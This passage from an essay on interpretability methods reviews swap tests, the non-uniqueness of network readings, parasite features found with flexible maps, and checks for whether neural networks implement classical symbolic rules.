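Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such a map could be found in practice, which a proof that it exists doesn't show. They used small networks trained on the task with two pairs, and compared rotations with a reversible neural network that can learn complicated maps. With rotations, the swap test worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the variables had become harder to find there. With the complicated maps, it worked almost perfectly in every layer. Those maps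 still scored over 80 percent on the swap test when the networks were untrained and had random weights.

They also tested Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with complicated maps, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of every size.

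In practice, even the complicated maps didn't work for every algorithm. One candidate algorithm for the task with pairs copies the first input unchanged and works out everything else in a single step. It stayed at around 50 percent with every kind of map, about what guessing would achieve. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small to learn the right map.

### Thousands of readings of one small network

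Even a simple network can leave a researcher with too many possible readings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network is small enough for a computer to check every possible reading.

The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still solve the task when the rest is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", whose value is consistent with the unit's activity. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average.

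Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of units that pass the swap test. Many algorithms besides the one in the hand-made network can do this task. For example, a program could check whether the first input is on without the second, then whether the second is on without the first. The researchers found 159 places where one of the two candidates fitted perfectly, and each candidate fitted in at least one place.

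As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one reading when the search started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four gates.

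That last result suggests that the problem arises partly because the task is so simple. With only four combinations of inputs, there are few chances to catch a wrong reading. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but the task those layers performed was simple too.

How much non-uniqueness matters also depends on the question. All the readings in this study are logic circuits, so someone who only asks whether the network computes with logic gates doesn't have to choose among them. Non-uniqueness is a much more serious problem for the dispute about symbols if one perfect reading is classical and another isn't.

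### Restricting the map

The obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Researchers often assume that networks store information in a form that later layers can read by weighted sums. If so, a rotation should be enough to find that information, and a map that needs many layers to find it is probably performing computation that the network doesn't.

This helps, but a simple map can also go wrong. For example, a network that adds three numbers might have one hidden unit that adds all three and sends the total to the output. A second hidden unit might add the first two but have no outgoing connection, so it doesn't affect the output.

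| | Total | Sum of the first two | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 + 4 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 + 1 + 5 | 13 | 8 | 13 |

Copying the second unit's activity from one run to the other has no effect, as expected. But suppose the researcher uses two new coordinates. The first is the sum of the first two numbers, which is the second unit's activity. The other is the third number, which is the first unit's activity minus the second unit's. For 2 + 3 + 4, these coordinates are 5 and 4. Replacing the 5 with 8 and converting back gives the first unit an activity of 8 + 4, or 12, so the network answers 12. The candidate algorithm predicts the same answer, and the test will succeed for any numbers.

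The network never adds the first two numbers when computing its answer. The swap worked because the translation carried information from the idle unit to the one that determines the output. If the idle unit held the first two numbers minus the third, a rotation would be enough to make the swap work.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a logic circuit of this kind. They are inclined to say that it implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the swaps give a researcher full control over the result, but they don't think that every true claim of implementation explains much. The minimal sense seems too weak to settle a dispute about how a network actually solves a problem. Fodor and Pylyshyn required that structure cause what the system does, and here the structure causes nothing until a researcher intervenes.

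Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such findings parasite features. They proved that linear maps can produce them when one direction in the hidden vectors separates the inputs clearly enough and another, possibly unrelated, direction controls the output. The proof for rotations requires stricter conditions.

They then found parasite features in real models. To find one of them, they trained a map on a rule that doesn't exist in English, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The map, a rotation plus an adjustable linear step on only two coordinates, made a Pythia model switch between singular and plural verbs according to the subject's gender.

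The other case is the carry in two-digit addition. Adding 27 and 64 gives 91 and requires a carry, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If a model uses a carry, replacing its representation of the carry in the first problem with the corresponding representation from the second should change its answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rotations alone had failed to locate a carry, but swaps like this worked with the slightly more flexible map. This would look like strong evidence that Llama does column addition.

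Two further checks suggest otherwise. Sutter and colleagues removed the two coordinates found with the map, and accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12 percent on average. Nearly half of all two-digit sums involve a carry, so losing the carry information should lower accuracy far more. A backup elsewhere in the model could explain the small drop. In the second check, the same carry information could also be made to raise or lower answers by amounts other than 10, which is harder to explain.

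The positions of unaltered inputs on the map were another clue to which cases were parasitic. In real subject-verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lie in the region where the model produces plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, the inputs were separated along one direction of the map, while the output changed along a direction at right angles to it. Successful swaps therefore don't show that Llama has a carry, though these results don't rule one out.

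### New inputs and simpler maps

Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a map by how well it predicts a network's behaviour on new inputs. For example, if a network compares a price with two limits, the variables that researchers found using prices in one currency should also explain its answers for prices in another. A map that has little to do with the network's workings would succeed on such inputs only by luck.

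The results with Pythia support this. When Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, the complicated maps did badly. McCoy and colleagues similarly tested their filler-role equation on pairs they had left out when fitting it.

But new inputs don't expose every mistake, and ablations catch different ones. The reading of the made-up adding network still passes on numbers that nobody has tried, and the parasite features also worked on test sentences and sums that their maps hadn't seen in training. An ablation shows that the reading of the adding network is wrong, because removing the idle unit changes nothing.

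Preferring the simplest map is sensible, but nobody has a principled way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. In the Pythia experiments, an eight-layer map fitted the largest model almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their fit improved roughly as the model got better at the task. This makes the rotations seem more trustworthy, though Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify the intuition. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that the smallest circuit should be chosen, since one extra unit seems a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

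### Systems whose workings are known

A method of reading networks is easier to trust if it gives the right answer where that answer is already known. In the best-known test of this kind, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor that ran old video games. When they disabled its transistors one at a time, they found some that were necessary for only one of the games. Each transistor does the same small electrical job whatever program is running, so it would be a mistake to call these the transistors "for" that game. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues write in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) that the methods failed to recover meaningful high-level properties of the chip, although its designers had built it from orderly modules.

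Researchers can also make neural networks whose algorithms they know. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. A reading of such a network is right if it recovers the program. But these weights are much tidier than those that training produces, so a method could pass this test and still fail on ordinary networks. The Alberta group had earlier tried the same kind of check with their mushroom network, which they trained to follow a decision tree.

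Méloux and colleagues tested over thirty measures to see which ones separate correct explanations from wrong ones. They collected ten simulated systems, some with discrete states and some with continuous states, that had agreed explanations. They then changed either the system or its explanation so that the two no longer matched, and applied the measures to the correct and broken versions.

Measures of how well an explanation reproduces a system's outputs were unreliable. So were measures of whether the explanation's variables can be read from the system's internal states, such as probe accuracy. Only measures based on interventions reliably distinguished right explanations from wrong ones, and only if the interventions also changed the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If a correct explanation leaves out half of a network, changing that half shouldn't affect the behaviour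 being explained.

The researchers built this requirement into a new measure, the causal abstraction error. It passed every test in all ten systems, sometimes with as few as 30 interventions. The benchmark slightly favors the measure, since the same group designed both. More importantly, the researchers wrote the maps between systems and explanations by hand. The benchmark therefore shows that the measure can detect a broken explanation when the map is fixed in advance, which is easier than detecting a false explanation when a search has chosen the map to make that explanation succeed. In the made-up adding network, for example, the two new coordinates account for both hidden units, so nothing is left over to change.

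### Checks for a classical solution

Suppose somebody claims that a network has learned modus ponens as a rule with variables. The claim should pass these checks:

1. **Prediction:** Before testing, the researcher says which states stand for P and for "if P then Q", and what the network does with them.
2. **Controls:** The method finds these states much more clearly in the trained network than in an untrained copy, and it fails on random labels.
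3. **Swaps:** Replacing P with another statement changes the conclusions the network accepts as the rule predicts. This also works for statements and positions that played no part in fitting the map.
4. **Normal use:** Removing the states damages modus ponens far more than removing random parts of the same size.
5. **Rivals:** The same kind of map doesn't fit absurd algorithms equally well, such as one that accepts a conclusion according to the length of its words.

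Researchers can also check a reading against the network's mistakes, which requires no intervention. Geiger and colleagues hold that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. If the network wrongly accepts an argument because it mistook one antecedent for another, the state for P should contain the wrong statement. Researchers can always save a failed rule by adding the mistake as an exception, but a rule with many exceptions predicts little about new arguments.

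### Checks for a non-classical solution

A claim that a network does not use a symbolic rule needs as much evidence as a claim that it does, because a search can easily miss symbols. The researcher should run the same search on a network built to use symbols and confirm that it finds them. The search should also cover combinations of units and several ways of assigning roles, since the pattern may not show up in single units.

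The claim should then describe what the network does instead, in enough detail to allow a prediction. Zhong and colleagues' account of the pizza method is detailed enough, because it predicts which sums a network will get wrong when only one of its circles remains. The statement "the representation is distributed" is too vague to allow a prediction like that.

Finally, the network's departures from the symbolic description have to contribute to its solution. Piccinini counts a computation as classical only if it is digital, so his definition makes it important to know whether a network uses the values between its supposed symbols. A researcher can test this by replacing each value with the nearest symbol's exact value while the network runs. If the network does just as well or better, the in-between values were probably noise. If it does clearly worse, they were part of the solution.
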